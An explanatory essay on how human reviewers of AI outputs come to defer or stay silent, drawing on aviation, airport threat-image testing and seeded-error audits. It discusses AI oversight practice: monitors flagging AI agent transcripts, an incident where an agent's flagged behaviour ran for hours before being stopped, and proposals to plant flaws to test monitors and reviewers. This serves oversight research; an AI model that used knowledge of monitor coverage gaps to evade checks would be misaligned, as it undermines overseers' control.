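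Giving reviewers the authority to stop an AI isn't enough. Most of Anthropic's testers let the planted dangerous command through, although they could have stopped it with one click. A quick alarm can also be followed by a slow stop. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. The reviewer may have been sensibly investigating during that time, or may have lacked the authority to stop the run.

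Giving reviewers the authority to stop work can backfire if one person's hunch halts an entire service. Toyota's two steps suggest how to avoid this. A reviewer who doubts an output could pause it at once and call a more experienced colleague. If reviewers raised several similar doubts in a day, the tool would pause.

### Challenging the captain

In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The crew knew the fuel was low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that teaches junior crew to voice concerns clearly and captains to invite them. The problem was common. In a 1994 study, America's National Transportation Safety Board found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors in 31 of 37 major accidents linked to crew performance.

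Reviews of the training by Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that it generally improved attitudes and behaviour, especially in simulators, but that its effect on accidents was unclear because accidents are rare and many other things improved at the same time. Crew members also still kept quiet despite the training. In a 2012 survey by Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote, 1,751 crew members at a European airline reported doing so in about half of the situations in which they felt they should have spoken up.

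Unlike an airline captain, an AI has no rank and can't take offence. The captain's counterpart in AI review is the manager who chose the tool, or the senior colleague who passed the case earlier. An office that copies the airlines' training should therefore include managers, because training only the reviewers would put the burden of speaking up on the people with the least power.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

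Some organisations ask one person to play devil's advocate and argue against the favoured option. This assumes that people go along with a decision because they hear no objections. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a member who truly disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately held the assigned view. Having a devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

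A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocates improved decisions compared with relying on an expert's plan alone. Nemeth's results suggest using them when an office has no real dissenters. If reviewers already have private doubts, the office would do better to draw those out. An official critic might even lead managers to think they had heard those doubts when they hadn't.

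An AI could easily play the critic, and people respond when AI systems disagree with one another. In one part of the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better*, 89 people made predictions and then saw advice from three AI systems. When all three contradicted a correct answer, people kept that answer in 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task. When one of the three dissented from the wrong majority, people kept their correct answer in 60% to 75% of cases. But they also resisted the majority more when it was right, so they were no more accurate overall in the cases where they had first disagreed with it. The comparison is also less certain because the dissent arose naturally, probably more often in hard cases. With five AI systems split three to two, the advice didn't improve people's accuracy.

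### Who should see a doubt

In the office of ten reviewers with different thresholds for objecting, one slightly more reluctant person was enough to keep eight others silent. Telling all ten how many colleagues privately doubt the tool could restart the chain of objections, because they would no longer have to wait for others to object openly.

An experiment in Saudi Arabia supports this idea. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Of the men who learned the true figure for their group, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. The method works only if most reviewers privately doubt the tool and don't realize how many others do. If only one in ten doubts it, publishing the figure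 will make the doubters feel more alone.

Reviewers may also object just to satisfy their managers. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the British regulator's early advice that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI. The regulator also advised that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they really assessed its outputs. A reviewer who knows about this monitoring has a reason to object now and then for show. An override quota would give every reviewer that reason.

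The antibiotic trial also shows how strongly people respond to figures about their own performance. Some doctors got monthly emails telling them whether they were among the "top performers" with the fewest unnecessary prescriptions, and their rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 20% to 4%. This was an improvement because the researchers could identify which prescriptions were unnecessary. An override rate alone doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones, so a similar email about overrides would push reviewers towards a rate that might be wrong.

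Reviewers' beliefs about their audience also matter. In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. So reviewers should probably take each doubt to someone who can act on the case but doesn't set their pay and has no stake in the tool. Colleagues and managers could see total numbers of doubts without names, and managers could also see a measure of whether the reviewers are catching errors.

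### Errors planted on purpose

Airports have long tested security officers by having X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage and record whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million fake threats and 728 officers. The system aimed to put a fake threat in 2.9% of bags and told officers at once whether they had found one.

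An officer's score was unreliable unless it was based on many fake threats. Reliability is the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in performance. At first, it took about 93 fake threats per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough indication, and 159 to reach 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues advise if the results have consequences for the officer. As scores rose towards the maximum, officers became harder to tell apart, and by the last six months it took 189 fake threats to reach 0.7 and 324 to reach 0.8.

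Officers who found more fake threats also did better when testers tried to smuggle real objects past them, so the measure was somewhat valid. But they caught 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than of the fake ones. In earlier research, officers thought that about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic. Officers may also relax once the machine shows that a bag contains no fake threat.

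At the airport's rate, a benefits reviewer who handles 200 drafts a day would see about six seeded errors, so collecting 100 would take about 17 working days. The ICO suggests a similar check, which it calls "mystery shopping". Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate for seeded errors among their indicators of real oversight.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents inside AI companies and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also propose that companies report how often senior staff reject deliberately flawed proposals for decisions reserved for people. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people who review flagged work. A high miss rate wouldn't necessarily be those reviewers' fault. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about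 50, so most planted flaws might never reach a person.

A reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test that plants only errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers using 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and acknowledges that the method doesn't measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that also included a clean copy of each paper, and planted subtle, clear and blatant errors. An audit of human reviewers needs both clean copies and errors that vary in how obvious they are.

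### An audit with 100 seeded errors

Suppose an office plants errors in 100 of its AI-drafted letters, with a safeguard that stops the errors from reaching claimants. Its reviewers reject 60 of these letters and approve 40. An outside researcher then promises the reviewers confidentiality and asks about the 40 they approved. They say they had doubted 30.

The 10 errors that nobody doubted suggest that reviewers weren't looking closely enough or couldn't recognise the error. The other 30 suggest that reviewers had a doubt but hid it or overruled it. To find out which, the researcher asks what the reviewers believed when they clicked "approve". The split in this table is invented too.

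| What the reviewer said about the approved error | Errors | Likely explanation | Changes to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought it was wrong." | 12 | Doubt hidden, or objecting seemed pointless | Quicker objections, protected reports, rejections that hold |
| "I had a doubt but trusted the AI." | 18 | Doubt overruled by deference | Graded doubt, a second look at strong doubts |
| "It looked fine." | 10 | Doubt never formed | Fewer cases per day, judging first on a sample |

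An office that knew only that its reviewers had missed 40% of the errors might have sent everyone on a course on spotting errors. The course would have targeted only a quarter of the missed errors.

These numbers are imprecise. With 100 independent errors, a 60% rejection rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Finding 30 doubts out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 60% to 86%, and finding 12 hidden doubts is compatible with a true share of about 18% to 45%, so the office can't be sure that deference is more common than concealment. If ten reviewers each judged ten of the errors, and each person's verdicts had a moderate correlation of 0.2, the 100 verdicts would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin on the rejection rate would grow to 16 points.

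Reviewers may also report doubts they didn't have at the time. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s showed that people who learn how something turned out overestimate how well they could have predicted it. A reviewer who hears that a letter contained a planted error may sincerely but wrongly remember doubting it. They may also claim a doubt because it looks better than admitting they missed the error.

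The researcher should therefore ask before revealing which letters were wrong, and mix in correct letters that the same reviewers approved. If the reviewers claim to have doubted a share *f* of the correct letters, the researcher can use *f* as a rough estimate of how often people claim a doubt they didn't have. The true share of doubted errors, *x*, then satisfies

*x* + *f*(1 − *x*) = 0.75

If *f* is 20%, *x* is about 69%, or between 27 and 28 of the 40 errors, and the diagnosis barely changes. If *f* is 60%, *x* is 37.5%, or 15 errors. Nobody would then have doubted most of the missed errors, and the office should worry more about inattention than about fear. The correction is crude because some doubts about correct letters are real, which makes it discount too many doubts, but doubts are also easier to invent about a wrong letter, which makes it discount too few.

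The 12 may also be too low, because a reviewer who knowingly approved a wrong refusal has good reason to say that it looked fine, even to an outsider who promises confidentiality. Having reviewers enter grades at the moment of approval would avoid the problem of memory, but not the fear of admitting a doubt.

The researcher should also check how many of the 60 rejections supervisors reversed. If they reversed many, some of the 12 hidden doubts may belong to reviewers who had already noticed that objecting changes little.
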